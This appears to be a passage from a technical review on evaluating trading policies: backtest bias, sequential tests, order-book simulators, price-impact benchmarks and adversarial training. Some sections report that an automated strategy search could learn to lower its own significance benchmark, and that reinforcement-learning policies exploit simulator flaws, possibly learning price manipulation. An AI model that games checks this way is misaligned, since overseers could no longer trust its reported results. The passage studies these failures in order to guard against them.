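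Combinatorial purged cross-validation holds out several blocks at once. With six blocks and two held out each time, there are 15 splits, and the firm can assemble the results into five complete test histories. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* cites experiments on artificial data in which the method helped separate real predictive ability from selection bias. The five histories contain the same days, so they add no new market events. The method also assumes that purging removes every important link between blocks. A policy that trains on the recovery from a crash may learn that falling prices soon rise again, and then do unrealistically well when tested on the crash.

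### Knowledge of the future

Some published results are too good for luck to explain. In *The Evolution of Reinforcement Learning in Quantitative Finance*, Pippas, Ludvig and Turkay (2024) surveyed 167 publications from 1996 to 2022 and found that the learning programs generally beat their benchmarks. They consider a Sharpe ratio above 3 exceptional, but two of the studies reported ratios of 21.2 and 217.68. If the second figure is annual, the average daily return was nearly 14 standard deviations above zero, so if returns were roughly normal, the strategy would essentially never have had a losing day.

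Pippas and colleagues suggest that such programs may have used information from the future. Many studies let a program observe a price and trade at that same price, although a real order would arrive later. They also criticise comparisons in which the learning program had more information than its benchmark, and tests that include successful companies such as Apple but leave out ones that failed. Most of the market-making studies they surveyed used simulated or artificial data. Because of these problems, the fact that nearly every program won is weak evidence that the programs were good.

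Language models can introduce future information into a backtest even when every input has the correct date. Suppose a model trained on text up to the end of 2024 decides whether to buy shares in a bank using only the news available in early March 2023. Its training text may have included articles about the banks that failed later that month.

Xu and colleagues examined 18 studies of trading with language models. Of the 16 where memorization was a concern, 11 didn't report whether the model's training data could have covered the test period, and five gave some information but didn't account for every model and test period. None of the studies corrected for the number of configurations tried, and one chose the risk setting that had the highest return during the test. Xu and colleagues picked the studies to compare different designs, so these proportions don't describe the whole field.

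The available remedies are incomplete. A researcher can ask the model what happened in the test period, but a failure to answer doesn't prove that the model lacks the information. Hiding company names may still leave enough clues to identify the companies. Testing on dates after the model's training ended is better, though the researcher usually has to trust the developer's stated date. If the model does worse on those dates than on earlier ones, the cause could be the lack of memorized outcomes or a change in the market. Models trained only on text from before a certain date avoid the problem if the dates on the text are reliable. Live trading also avoids it because the outcomes haven't happened yet.

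### Tests for a search that never stops

Researchers usually correct for selection bias at the end of a search, but an automated researcher can keep proposing strategies indefinitely. Gençay built the deflated benchmark into the search. A language model proposed a strategy, received the backtest results and tried again, typically 100 times. In 37 searches, the program could report a strategy only if its Sharpe ratio exceeded the best expected from as many worthless strategies as it had tried. It reported no discovery in 36 of them. In 16 searches without the rule, it reported a strategy every time.

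On later data, the 95 per cent interval for every selected strategy's Sharpe ratio included zero. This is consistent with the rule having been right to refuse, but the main test covered only four years, which gives a standard error of about 0.5. A test that short would often fail to detect a true Sharpe ratio as high as 1.

Gençay also shows that a program could learn to lower the benchmark, which is the spread of the scores so far multiplied by K(N). If the program has tried 50 strategies and adds one with exactly the average score, the spread falls by about 1 per cent while K(N) rises by about 0.3 per cent. The benchmark therefore falls, and an earlier strategy may now pass. Setting a minimum spread limits how far the benchmark can fall, and never letting it fall removes the direct gain from adding such strategies.

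*Can We Stop the Backtest Yet?* (Benhamou, Ohana and colleagues, 2026) uses a different test that stays valid however often the firm looks at the results. The firm must fix each strategy before testing it, and only returns after that point count. Each strategy starts with an imaginary $1. Every day, the test turns the strategy's return after costs into a score Y between −1 and 1 and multiplies the stake by 1 + λY, where λ is a bet size chosen in advance. If the expected score is never above zero, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. When 24 strategies share a 5 per cent allowance for error, each must reach $480 to pass.

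The researchers ran 24 trading rules through 3,000 artificial histories in which none had an edge. An ordinary 5 per cent test, repeated as the data came in, wrongly approved at least one rule in 94.5 per cent of the histories. The new test approved none. They then gave one rule a real advantage and ran the new test for a little over 11 years of trading days:

| Annual advantage before costs | Histories in which the test approved the rule | Median time to approval |
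|---|---|---|
| 4.8% | 0% | – |
| 9.6% | 8% | 10.2 years |
| 14.4% | 70% | 9.2 years |
| 19.2% | 99% | 6.9 years |
| 28.8% | 100% | 4.2 years |

In a separate experiment, a program chose which strategies to register based on their past scores. None of the strategies had an edge. The new test falsely approved at least one in 1.8 per cent of the searches, compared with 93 per cent for the repeated ordinary test. On actual prices from 2015 to 2026, none of the 24 rules passed the new test. Only two had made money on average, so this result doesn't show how well the test would detect a good strategy in a real market.

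Waiting four to ten years is impractical for a policy that may stop working in months. The guarantee also covers only strategies that never had an edge. If a policy was profitable for five years and then stopped making money, its stake may still be high, so the firm needs a new test, with its own share of the error allowance, to check whether the policy still works. A market maker with many independent trades each day might gather evidence faster, but trades that all gain or lose on the same price move would help much less.

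Limiting the daily score creates another problem for market makers. Suppose a policy gains $1 on 99.6 per cent of days and loses $400 on the rest, for an average loss of 60 cents a day. If the score is capped at 1 for a gain of $5 or more and at −1 for a loss of $5 or more, an ordinary day scores 0.2 and a $400 loss scores −1. The average score is about 0.195, so the policy will probably pass eventually. Benhamou and colleagues acknowledge that the limit can hide rare losses, and they also keep the full returns alongside the scores.

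### What a quiet record rules out

Keeping the full returns helps only if a disaster has already happened. If a disaster has probability p each day, and the days are independent, the chance of 250 days without one is (1 − p)^250. This equals 5 per cent when p is about 1.2 per cent. So after a year of 250 trading days without a disaster, a firm can say with 95 per cent confidence only that p is no higher than about 1.2 per cent, or about three disasters a year.

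The policy may still lose money on average, as with the market maker's $2 gains and $50 losses. If it earns $1,000 on a quiet day and loses $100,000 in a disaster, a 1.2 per cent daily chance of disaster means an average loss of about $200 a day. The deflated Sharpe ratio doesn't help here because it uses the skewness of the record, which contains no large loss.

A record without disasters is even less informative when a firm chooses policies by their backtests. If it tests 100 policies that each average one disaster a year, about 37 will have none in a given year, and those will tend to have the best backtests.

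To show with the same confidence that disasters happen less than once in ten years, the firm would need about 7,500 quiet days, or 30 years. Replaying the same year 1,000 times with different random choices by the policy may reveal some of its mistakes, but it doesn't add market days. The calculation is also too favourable if dangerous conditions come in long spells. If a year effectively contains ten independent stretches of 25 days, a quiet year is still consistent with a chance of disaster as high as 26 per cent in each stretch. None of these figures applies to next year if the market changes.

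### Results after launch

Results after launch show how much of a backtest's average return persists. Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests*, studied 1,726 strategies that ten large financial institutions sold to professional investors between 2009 and 2025, using backtests to market them. Liu compared returns just before and after launch, scaling each strategy to an annual volatility of 10 per cent so that riskier ones didn't dominate.

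| Period compared | Average annual return before launch | After launch | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months before and after | 3.6% | 1.5% | −2.1 |
| 12 months before and after | 4.1% | 1.0% | −3.1 |

At this volatility, the 12-month figures correspond to a fall in the Sharpe ratio from about 0.4 to 0.1. Returns fell most for commodities, by 4.6 percentage points over 12 months, and least for interest-rate strategies, by 0.7.

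Strategies did worse after launch if similar ones had recently done unusually well. Liu sorted the strategies into five groups by this recent performance. Returns rose by about 0.8 points after launch in the group where it was poorest, and fell by about 3.5 to 4.5 points in the two where it was best. Correcting for the number of trials would not remove this effect, because a good period can raise every candidate's returns at once.

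The backtests were also poor predictors of which strategies would do well. Among strategies of the same type launched in the same year, an extra percentage point of return in the year before launch was associated with only 0.14 points of extra return in the year after. This fell to 0.03 points when Liu subtracted the average return of similar strategies from the return after launch.

These products follow fixed rules, so the study doesn't measure how much a learned policy loses after launch. The returns are before trading costs, so investors probably did worse than the figures suggest. The sample also leaves out strategies that the institutions considered but never launched. Liu works for Resonanz Capital, the asset manager that supplied the data, though the paper says the firm had no part in designing the tests and no financial interest in the strategies.

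Liu uses these results to discount backtests, multiplying the backtested return by 0.137 and then subtracting five percentage points for each standard deviation by which recent conditions were better than usual. A strategy with a 12 per cent backtested return, launched when conditions were 1.5 standard deviations better than usual, would then have an expected return of about −6 per cent. The five-point deduction looks too large. Liu chose it to match a gap of about four points between the best and worst conditions, but under a normal distribution the average conditions in those two groups are about 2.8 standard deviations apart. A four-point gap therefore implies a deduction of roughly 1.5 points per standard deviation, which would make the expected return in the example about −0.6 per cent.

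## Simulated markets and their response to a policy's orders

A historical replay covers only one past, and the other traders in it never respond to the policy. A simulated market generates new orders as it runs, so a firm can produce as many trading days as it wants, and the policy's own orders can affect what happens next. Simulating that effect accurately is the hard part. Many simulators now produce trading that looks much like real trading, but in tests published in October 2026, five of the newest reacted far too strongly to large orders.

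### Orders that arrive at random

The simplest simulators draw orders at random. In a Poisson model, limit orders, market orders and cancellations each arrive at their own average rate, regardless of what came before. Calibrating the model mostly means counting how often each type of order appears in the data. In their review *Limit Order Book Simulations*, Jain, Firoozye and colleagues (2024) note that these models reproduce basic features such as the usual spread and the average volume at each price. But the models don't reproduce the bursts in which real orders arrive, and most don't simulate market impact realistically.

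Queue-reactive models let the rates depend on the state of the order book. Noble and colleagues describe that state by the spread and the imbalance. The imbalance is the number of shares wanted at the best bid minus the number offered at the best ask, divided by the sum of the two. With 600 shares wanted and 200 offered, it is 0.5. Their simulator looks up the current state, draws the next event, its size and the waiting time from distributions based on the data for that state, updates the book and repeats.

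The model was calibrated on two years of trading in four American stocks, and the Pfizer version was run for 1,000 simulated trading hours. It matched the real mix of orders and the average five-minute volatility, but produced too few large price moves because it doesn't include unexpected news. A market maker tested in this model would therefore face too few of the moves that cause its largest losses.

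In the real data, the most common gap between events was about 29 microseconds, roughly the time a nearby computer needs to receive an update and send an order back. About a quarter of events followed the previous one sooner than that, too soon to be a reaction to it. Many of them probably came from traders racing to act on the same signal. A simulator that spaces arrivals at random leaves out these races, so it fills a fast policy's orders too often.

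In the basic model, a trade also affects later orders only through the change it makes to the book. On a real exchange, the price usually falls part of the way back after a large purchase pushes it up. To reproduce this, Noble and colleagues added a running total of recent buying minus recent selling, in which a trade from 50 seconds ago counts about 35 per cent as much as a new one. After heavy buying, the simulator makes sell orders more likely.

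The researchers simulated a strategy that traded on a forecast, with and without market impact. As they let it hold larger positions, its profit kept rising without impact but levelled off or fell with it. This is a useful warning about testing without impact, but the researchers set the strength of the market's reaction to match a curve taken from theory. The results therefore depend on that curve, and the simulator can't be used to check whether the curve is right.

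Hawkes models get bursts of orders by letting each order temporarily raise the rate of later ones. The rate of orders of type i at time t is

λᵢ(t) = μᵢ + the sum of φⱼᵢ(t − s) over all earlier orders

where μᵢ is a base rate, s is the time of an earlier order, j is its type, and φⱼᵢ is the extra rate that it adds, which fades with time. If each order triggers 0.8 further orders on average, every order that arrives for outside reasons leads to 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 orders in total, counting itself.

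Hawkes models are much harder to calibrate. A model with 12 types of order has 144 of these φ functions, and the shape assumed for them can change the results considerably. Jain and colleagues point out that the models already include some market impact, because past orders affect later ones. In one simple Hawkes model they describe, the price rose more and more slowly during a large order and then fell back, as it does in real markets.

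### Markets made of simulated traders

Agent-based simulators model the traders instead of the order flow. The best known is ABIDES, which Byrd, Hybinette and Balch released as open-source software (*ABIDES*, 2019). One program acts as the exchange, and the others act as traders that communicate with it through messages modelled on Nasdaq's. Messages take time to arrive, and traders that take longer to compute a decision act later. Fernández Vicente used ABIDES to train the market makers described earlier, which had large gains and losses.

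In the original paper, 100 background traders simulate a real trading day. At intervals, each one cancels its old orders, receives a noisy observation of the historical price and uses this to update its estimate of the price. It then buys if the simulated price is below the new estimate and sells if it is above. The simulated price therefore tends to follow the historical one, but the traders still respond to the orders in the simulated market.

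ABIDES can also run the same day twice, with and without one extra order. Each trader has its own stream of random numbers, so the extra order doesn't change the numbers other traders draw, and any difference between the runs comes from that order. Byrd and colleagues used this to add one large purchase of IBM shares at 10 a.m. on 30 September 2008. When the order was for 30 per cent of the shares on offer near the best price, the buyer's average profit was $2,633. When it was for 190 per cent, the profit was $12,502, because the order had pushed the price up. These were paper profits, since the buyer never sold the shares. A learning program rewarded for paper profits like these would learn to buy as much as possible.

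Real exchange data rarely identify the traders, so designers must choose the types, numbers and habits of simulated traders largely by judgement. Those choices determine how an order affects the price. When Balch and colleagues found that the price settled at a new level after a large order, one of their explanations was that each simulated trader valued an extra share less the more shares it already held. The large order took shares that these traders would otherwise have bought, so they held fewer and would pay more for another. The lasting impact therefore came at least partly from a rule the researchers had chosen, and the experiment couldn't show that real traders follow it.

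Some newer simulators use language models as the traders. *Macro Control and Capability Evaluation of Black-Box World Models* (2026) mentions one with 15,000 traders, and notes that researchers have judged these markets by how closely their statistics match history rather than by how they respond to controlled changes.

### Neural networks that write order messages

The newest simulators treat an exchange's stream of messages like text. In *Adversarial Post-Training of Foundation Models for High-Frequency Trading*, Bismuth, Mohl and colleagues (2026) split each message into 26 tokens, short codes for details such as the order's type, direction, price and size. A neural network reads the last 500 messages and predicts the next token. The program draws a token from the most likely candidates, repeats this until it has a complete message, and passes the message to software that matches orders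 as an exchange does. A policy can add its own orders to the same stream.

The simulator is calibrated by training a network, so nobody has to specify how traders behave, but training requires a great deal of data. This network had 78.5 million parameters and was trained on about 48 billion tokens of trading data for Google's shares.

The network is trained on real messages, but in use it generates each message from its own earlier ones, so a small mistake becomes part of the input for the next message. Over 500 generated messages, the gap between generated and real trading grew by a factor of 3.1. At the test period's average pace, 500 messages in Google's shares take about two seconds.

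Bismuth and colleagues reduced the problem with a second network, a critic trained to distinguish real messages from generated ones. Adjusting the generator to score better with the critic cut the growth in error to 2.3 times and improved resemblance to real data by 17.6 per cent. When this adjustment went on too long, the generator's score kept rising but its trading became less realistic, so they used a separate measure to decide when to stop.

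### Resemblance to past data

*LOB-Bench* (Nagy, Frey and colleagues, 2025) introduced that separate measure to replace comparisons by eye. The benchmark calculates a statistic, such as the spread, throughout the real and the generated data and measures how far apart the two distributions are. Suppose the spread is one tick 80 per cent of the time in the real data and 70 per cent in the generated data, and two ticks the rest of the time. One of the benchmark's two distances adds the differences, 0.1 and 0.1, and halves the total to get 0.1. This distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap.

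LOB-Bench repeats this for volumes, imbalance, the time between messages and other features. It also checks whether these features vary together as they should, and whether errors grow over longer runs. Nagy and colleagues tested five generators on trading in Google and Intel shares. The networks that generated messages one at a time did better than the older kinds of model, but the simulated data resembled real data less as the runs got longer.

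Resemblance to real trading is weak evidence that a simulator reacts correctly to orders. An unchanged recording resembles real trading almost perfectly but doesn't react at all. LOB-Bench compares how the price moves, on average, after single events such as a market order. In the generated data, however, the generator itself produced those events. As with impact estimated from traders' records, a match between the real and generated price moves doesn't separate the effect of buying from the effect of the news that prompted it, so it doesn't show how much an extra purchase by a policy would move the price.

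*TradeFM* (2026), which offers a generator for training trading programs, injects orders at ten times the normal frequency and reports that the price responds realistically. Researchers need a measurement of price impact in real markets to judge whether the response is the right size.

### The square-root law

The usual yardstick is the square-root law, which gives the average price change caused by a large order that a trader splits into many small ones:

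I = Y·σ·√(Q/V)

Here Q is the total size of the order, V is the day's trading volume, σ is the daily volatility and Y is a constant called the amplitude. With a volatility of 2 per cent, an order for 1 per cent of the day's volume and Y = 0.5, the impact is 0.5 × 2 × √0.01 = 0.1 per cent, or 10 basis points. An order four times as large moves the price only twice as much, by 20 basis points.

The best evidence for the square root is in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?* (Sato and Kanazawa, 2024), which covers every account that traded on the Tokyo Stock Exchange over almost eight years. Sato and Kanazawa fitted the power of Q/V separately for each stock, in two periods. Their 2,299 estimates averaged 0.489, or 0.500 after correcting for a small bias in the method. Chance could explain most of the variation between stocks.

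The amplitude is less certain. Sato and Kanazawa found an average of 0.84 per stock, which would raise the impact in the example to about 17 basis points. *Generating realistic metaorders from public data* (2025) estimates 0.5 from anonymous trades in French shares and Euro Stoxx index futures. But this is not an independent measurement, because it relies on guesses about which trades belonged together and on tuning the assumed number of traders.

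Researchers also disagree about where the law comes from. *The "double" square-root law* (2025) reports that it holds even for artificial large orders made by shuffling the traders' identities, which suggests that it comes from how markets absorb any order, whatever the trader knows. *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law* (2026) finds that another explanation depends on a far from trivial assumption. A simulator can reproduce the law without resolving this disagreement, but its designers can't be sure which mechanism to build in.

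### The LOB-Impact Benchmark

Nigmatulin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LOB-Impact Benchmark*, used the law to test five neural generators on five stocks: AMD, Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and Electronic Arts. The generators had trained on eight companies' messages up to December 2025, and the test used data from January 2026. Only Electronic Arts was not in the training data.

Each run began with a stretch of real messages. The researchers then inserted 100 market orders of typical size, letting the generator write messages between them. They spaced their orders to make up 10 per cent of all market orders. For AMD, this meant orders for 20 shares about 400 messages apart, or some 40,000 generated messages per run. They did 1,024 runs with purchases and 1,024 with sales, over 20 trading days.

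Subtracting the price change in the selling runs from the price change in the buying runs, then halving the difference, removes any drift that the orders didn't cause. If the price rises by 30 cents in the buying runs and falls by 10 cents in the selling runs, the impact is 20 cents and the drift is 10 cents.

The researchers repeated every run with a blind control to separate the generator's reaction from the direct impact of using up the shares on offer. In the control, the inserted orders still traded in the book, but the generator did not receive them. The impact was at least three times as large when the generator received the orders as when it did not in all 25 combinations of generator and stock, and more than ten times as large in 16 of them. The generators had therefore learned to react to large orders, although nobody had trained them to do so.

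The reaction had the wrong shape and size. The table shows the results for AMD. The exponent is the power to which Q/V is raised, which is 0.5 under the square-root law. For the last column, the researchers sent only ten orders and then waited ten times as long as the sending took. S5, Mamba3 and GDN are network designs, and "4k" marks a version that reads 4,000 earlier messages instead of 500.

| Generator | Exponent | Amplitude Y | Impact remaining after the wait, as a share of the peak |
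|---|---|---|---|
| S5-120M | 0.66 | 2.2 | 1.19 |
| S5-4k | 0.79 | 4.0 | 1.15 |
| Mamba3 | 0.87 | 7.7 | 1.16 |
| Mamba3-4k | 0.93 | 8.4 | 1.36 |
| GDN | 0.90 | 8.6 | 0.88 |
| Real markets, from earlier studies | about 0.5 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

With an exponent of 0.93, an order ten times as large has 8.5 times the impact, compared with 3.2 times under the square-root law. The amplitudes are 4 to 17 times the usual figure of 0.5, or roughly 3 to 10 times the Tokyo average. In four of the five generators, the price kept moving in the order's direction after the last piece had traded.

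Results for the other stocks were similar or worse:

| Stock | Exponents | Amplitudes |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | 0.66–0.93 | 2.2–8.6 |
| Microsoft | 0.63–0.86 | 3.1–8.8 |
| Google | 0.73–1.21 | 1.7–12.6 |
| Nvidia | 0.97–1.15 | 7.4–19.1 |
| Electronic Arts | 0.84–1.12 | 12.2–49.5 |

All 25 exponents were above 0.5 by more than their margins of error. The largest amplitudes were for Electronic Arts, which was not in the training data. A generator's reaction may therefore be least reliable on stocks it has never trained on, though one stock is too few to establish this.

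In a few cases the impact did shrink after the orders stopped. For Google stock, the impact in two generators ended at 0.18 and 0.24 of its peak. Nigmatulin and colleagues don't count this as recovery because these generators' prices also drifted heavily without any inserted orders. That caution is reasonable, but subtracting the results for sales from those for purchases should already have removed an ordinary drift, so the cause of these declines is unclear.

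The measurements look sound. When impact with a known exponent was planted in recorded data, the method always underestimated the exponent, but by at most 0.11. In 500 trials with no impact, it never detected any. It also correctly found none in a plain replay of the recording or, for most of the stocks, in a Hawkes model. The comparison with real markets is less exact because the real-market values come from other studies, which used different stocks, dates and ways of splitting orders.

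Models that resembled past data more closely did not reliably produce better price impact. On AMD, Mamba3 was closer to real data than S5-120M on one of the main LOB-Bench scores, but its impact exponent and amplitude were much further from the usual values. Across all the models tested, including simpler ones, those that resembled real data more closely tended to have better exponents on Google (correlation 0.54) and worse ones on Microsoft (−0.71). A firm that chose its simulator by resemblance alone could easily pick one that responds less realistically to orders.

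Nigmatulin and colleagues suggest that the simulated order book doesn't refill properly. On a real exchange, new sell orders arrive after each purchase and partly reverse the price rise before the next one, which is why 100 equal purchases can move the price only about ten times as far as one. If the rises don't fade, they add up almost in full, so the exponent is near 1 and the price doesn't fall back afterwards.

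They tentatively attribute the problem with price recovery to the generators' short memory, since a generator needs some record of the price before the large order began. For AMD, a window of 500 messages covers little more than the gap between two of the inserted orders. Versions with 4,000-message windows did no better, but those windows cover only a tenth of the order, so the explanation is still untested.

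The study covers one month, one exchange, one rate of trading and one way of splitting an order, and uses only market orders. The authors warn that a somewhat unusual month could move an exponent by more than its stated margin of error. Market makers mostly use limit orders, whose impact the benchmark doesn't measure.

### How a policy exploits a simulator's errors

An error in a simulator does more damage when a policy is trained in it, because training searches for whatever earns the highest reward and so tends to find any sequence of orders that is profitable only because of the error. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey, lists this among the main risks of reinforcement learning in trading and warns that such policies can fail badly on new data.

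A drifting price is the simplest case. When one of the generators was left alone, AMD's price fell by an average of 251 ticks ($2.51) over a run. A program trained there could make money just by selling short at the start.

If a simulator leaves out the price's recovery after a trade, a policy can learn a less obvious mistake, which is to trade too quickly. Suppose a policy has to buy two lots, and the first purchase raises the price by 4 cents. On the real market, half of that rise disappears in ten minutes, so waiting that long saves 2 cents a share on the second lot. In a simulator without recovery, waiting saves nothing and exposes the policy to other price changes. If its reward includes a penalty for that risk, the policy will learn to buy both lots at once.

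A simulator can also have a flaw, unnoticed by its designers, that lets a policy profit repeatedly from its own effect on prices. Suppose each trade moves the price permanently by one cent times the square root of its size in shares. A policy buys one share at a time, paying 100.00, 100.01, 100.02 and 100.03, which leaves the price at 100.04. It then sells all four together at 100.04 and gains 10 cents. The policy profits because four single-share purchases raise the price by 4 cents, while one sale of four shares lowers it by only 2. A designer could create this flaw by applying the square-root law to every trade separately and leaving out the price recovery that follows.

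Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, tested whether a program would find such a loophole without help. Their simulated market had random price changes, permanent impact of this kind, and a separate cost that grew with the size of each trade. The program had 21 steps to trade and had to finish with no shares, so it couldn't profit by betting on a trend.

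At moderate volatility, the learning method found profitable round trips from a fairly small amount of data, without being given the impact formula. It also beat a rival method that was given the form of the formula but had to estimate its parameters from the same amount of data. The rival did better at low volatility, and neither method could find the profitable trades at high volatility. A policy that exploits a loophole found only in the simulator will lose money when it tries the same trades on a real exchange. If the loophole also exists in the real market, the policy may have learned to manipulate prices.

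A firm can test whether a policy depends on a particular impact rule by running it under several, including one with strong price recovery and one with almost none. A policy that makes money under only one of them probably depends on that rule. This test won't catch an error that all the simulators share, such as too few large price moves.

### The case for simulation

Simulation is still the cheapest way to let a policy make its early mistakes, because one that begins by quoting at random loses no real money. Many faults show up even if the simulated market responds unrealistically to the policy's orders. For example, almost any simulator will reveal a policy that keeps buying after it has reached its position limit.

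A firm can also simulate events that its records don't contain. Jain and colleagues describe a 2012 model, by Paddrik and colleagues, of the May 2010 "flash crash", when American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. The model had six types of trader, and a large sale could set off a crash as market makers and other fast traders withdrew. A firm could test its policy on hundreds of variations of this crash, but they may not resemble the next crash, because the people who wrote the model's rules knew how the 2010 crash had unfolded.

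Repeatable runs make comparisons much more precise. Suppose the daily profits of two policies each have a standard deviation of $1,000. If the firm simulates them with separate random numbers, the difference between their profits has a standard deviation of $1,414. If it uses the same random numbers for both and their profits have a correlation of 0.95, that standard deviation drops to $316, and the firm needs only a twentieth as many runs for the same precision. A firm can't repeat market conditions this way on a real exchange. But extra runs reduce only the error due to chance. If the simulator exaggerates a policy's profit by $500 a day, the estimate will still be about $500 too high after a million runs.

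For these reasons, Jain and colleagues recommend training on a mixture of simulated and real data, or at least setting real data aside for a final test. That test would usually be a replay, so it can reveal unrealistic price patterns in the simulator but not errors in its model of market impact.

### Checks against real trading

The most convincing check would be to train a policy in a simulator, run it on a real exchange and compare the results. None of the simulator studies described here did this. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* finds the same gap in the 2006 execution study by Nevmyvaka and colleagues and in a 2018 study of automated bidding for online advertisements.

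A firm that already trades can check parts of a simulator against its own records. Noble and colleagues suggest fitting the impact curve to the firm's past large orders and using its record of missed orders to estimate how often it loses a race. If the large orders moved the price by an average of 12 basis points and the simulator gives 40 for the same orders, the firm knows before training starts that the policy will learn the wrong costs. But the records cover only the sizes and speeds at which the firm has traded, and a learned policy may well choose others.

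## Experiments on markets that change

Even a perfectly accurate simulator models only the market its data came from. By the time a firm starts using a policy, volatility may have doubled, a new competitor may have entered, or a pattern the policy relies on may have reversed. Researchers have tested policies in changing markets, but mostly under conditions that had already appeared in training.

### Four kinds of change

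Changes in volatility and order flow are the easiest to see. A firm can measure price moves and count market orders without trading, and it knows when announcements are scheduled. It can also test a policy across a wide range of volatility before launch.

A change in the meaning of a signal is harder to notice because the policy's inputs look the same. Suppose the price has usually risen when the order book showed more buying than selling, and then some traders begin placing and cancelling buy orders to mislead others. The book still shows more buying, but the price no longer tends to rise. The firm can check for this on public data without trading, but it needs about 600 independent predictions to tell a signal that is right 55 per cent of the time from one that has dropped to 50 per cent. A signal that makes a prediction every minute produces that many in less than two trading days, while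 a daily signal takes almost two and a half years.

The other two kinds of change appear only after deployment, so earlier records don't contain them. Competitors may adapt to the new policy, for example by learning to predict its orders, and the policy's own trading may alter how prices move. A small trial may also miss both effects if other traders react only once the policy trades in large amounts.

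### Volatility and inventory

The Avellaneda-Stoikov inventory correction is γσ²(T − t) per share held, so it quadruples when volatility, σ, doubles. With γ = 0.1, σ = 2 and a quarter of the session left, the correction is 0.1 per share. If σ rises to 4, the correction should be 0.4.

A policy trained only in the calm market and then fixed still uses a correction of 0.1. When it holds one share and k is 1.5, customers take its offer 1.35 times as often as they hit its bid. With the right correction, the ratio would be 3.3. The policy therefore sells its inventory too slowly when holding it has become more dangerous.

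In the model, if the correction stays at c per share, the market maker's inventory varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√(2kc), which is 1.8 shares when c is 0.1 and 0.9 shares when c is 0.4. A market maker that follows the formula therefore halves its typical position when volatility doubles, which keeps its inventory risk about the same. The fixed policy's typical position stays the same, so its inventory risk doubles. A tester can check for this fault before launch by raising the volatility in a simulator and seeing whether the policy's positions shrink.

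### Adversarial training

*Robust Market Making via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Spooner and Savani, 2020) was an early attempt to prepare market makers for change. It trains a market maker against an adversary, a second program that controls market conditions and gains whatever the market maker loses. At each of 200 steps in a session, the adversary sets the price trend, the order arrival rate, and how quickly orders drop off as a quote moves away from the mid-price. It can vary the last two by up to 25 per cent from Avellaneda and Stoikov's values. It also receives the market maker's inventory as an input.

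An adversary that controlled only the trend learned to push the price down whenever the market maker held shares and up whenever it was short. The market maker's best defence was to keep its inventory small.

*Robust Market Making* (Wang, Ventre and Polukarov, 2023) later repeated the experiment with new software and a different learning algorithm. The table compares market makers from both studies that were rewarded for plain profit and tested in the same unchanging market. The ratio is the mean profit per session divided by its standard deviation across sessions, so it isn't comparable with an annual Sharpe ratio.

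| Conditions in training | 2020 study: profit (standard deviation) | Ratio | 2023 study: profit (standard deviation) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanging | 67.0 (12.0) | 5.6 | 66.8 (11.3) | 5.9 |
| Drawn at random for each session | 66.7 (11.8) | 5.7 | 61.0 (4.1) | 14.8 |
| Adversary controls order arrivals only | 66.9 (13.1) | 5.1 | 54.6 (4.1) | 13.4 |
| Adversary controls everything | 65.1 (6.7) | 9.8 | 57.7 (3.5) | 16.5 |

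In the 2020 study, the full adversary cut the variation in profit almost in half and lowered average profit by 3 per cent. This is very close to the result of Avellaneda and Stoikov's inventory strategy at γ = 0.1, which made a profit of 65.0 with a standard deviation of 6.6. The market maker had apparently learned similar inventory control without being given the formula. But a small inventory penalty achieved most of the same improvement without an adversary, with a profit of 66.1 and a standard deviation of 7.4.

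The two studies had different results on what makes the method work. Random conditions and an adversary that controlled only order arrivals each barely helped in the first study but produced most of the improvement in the second. Wang and colleagues trained the adversary first and then kept it fixed, while Spooner and Savani trained both programs together. The learning algorithm and training order may therefore matter as much as the adversary. Reducing risk also lowered profit more in the second study, where the full adversary cut the average profit by 14 per cent.

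The unchanging test market lay in the middle of the training ranges. When Spooner and Savani varied the conditions at random during testing, the variance of profit rose by 98 per cent for market makers trained in the unchanging market and by 86 per cent for those trained on random conditions. They report that adversarial training did best here too, but the test conditions came from the same ranges as in training. Both studies kept volatility at 2. The market makers observed only the time and their inventory, so they couldn't have responded directly to a rise in volatility.

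Wang and colleagues also let the market maker withdraw one or both of its quotes. It kept both more than 95 per cent of the time, and the best ratio rose only from 16.5 to 16.6. They suggest that inventory risk was too small to make withdrawal worthwhile, since each trade was for a single unit. Volatility was also constant, so there was no turbulent period to avoid. Bai and colleagues describe another variation, in which Gašperov and Kostanjčar (2021) used an adversary that moves the market maker's quotes instead of changing the market.

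### Training in a varying market

Zimmer and Costa varied the volatility in their simulator. Orders arrive in bursts, turbulent periods cluster together, and the price trend and the spread fluctuate around fixed averages. Their agent trained for 10,000 simulated days, with about one observation a minute. It received moving averages of past returns as well as the order book, so it could infer something about current conditions.

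In 100 test sessions, the agent earned an annualised 1.3 per cent, the benchmark formula earned 0.8 per cent, and holding the asset lost 0.6 per cent. The agent's Sortino ratio, which resembles the Sharpe ratio but counts only downside variation, was 0.75, against 0.43 for the benchmark. The benchmark's missing inventory term and the small number of sessions both weaken the comparison. If the reported volatilities describe differences between sessions, the agent's advantage in average return is only about one standard error.

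The test sessions also used the same settings as the training sessions, so the agent faced new days in the same kind of market. A policy can learn that a trend always returns to the same average. The researchers could have tested the agent on conditions outside its training by doubling the average volatility after training ended, or by giving the trend a different average.

### A rule that failed on other stocks

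MohammadpourAzari and colleagues developed a trading rule on 24 stocks, mainly in energy, materials, mining and utilities, and then tested it on 82 others from a wider range of sectors. A statistical model used 40 features, such as past returns and accounting ratios, to predict which stocks would do better than the rest. The rule traded against these predictions, so it depended on the relationship between the predictions and actual returns staying the same.

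On the 82 stocks, from 2017 to 2025, the rule trailed equal holdings by 0.43 per cent a year (95 per cent interval for the difference in return, −1.33 to +0.44 per cent). Trading with the predictions instead trailed equal holdings by 0.19 or 0.30 per cent a year, depending on the version of the model. Compared with a cautious portfolio that ignored the predictions, it gained in some periods and then lost those gains, so the useful direction of the signal seems to have changed over time.

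This is weak evidence that a good rule broke down, because the method hadn't beaten equal holdings on the original 24 stocks. The test shows that the direction of a weak signal didn't carry over to other companies. It doesn't show how the rule would do in a later market, because the data for both groups of stocks covered the same years.

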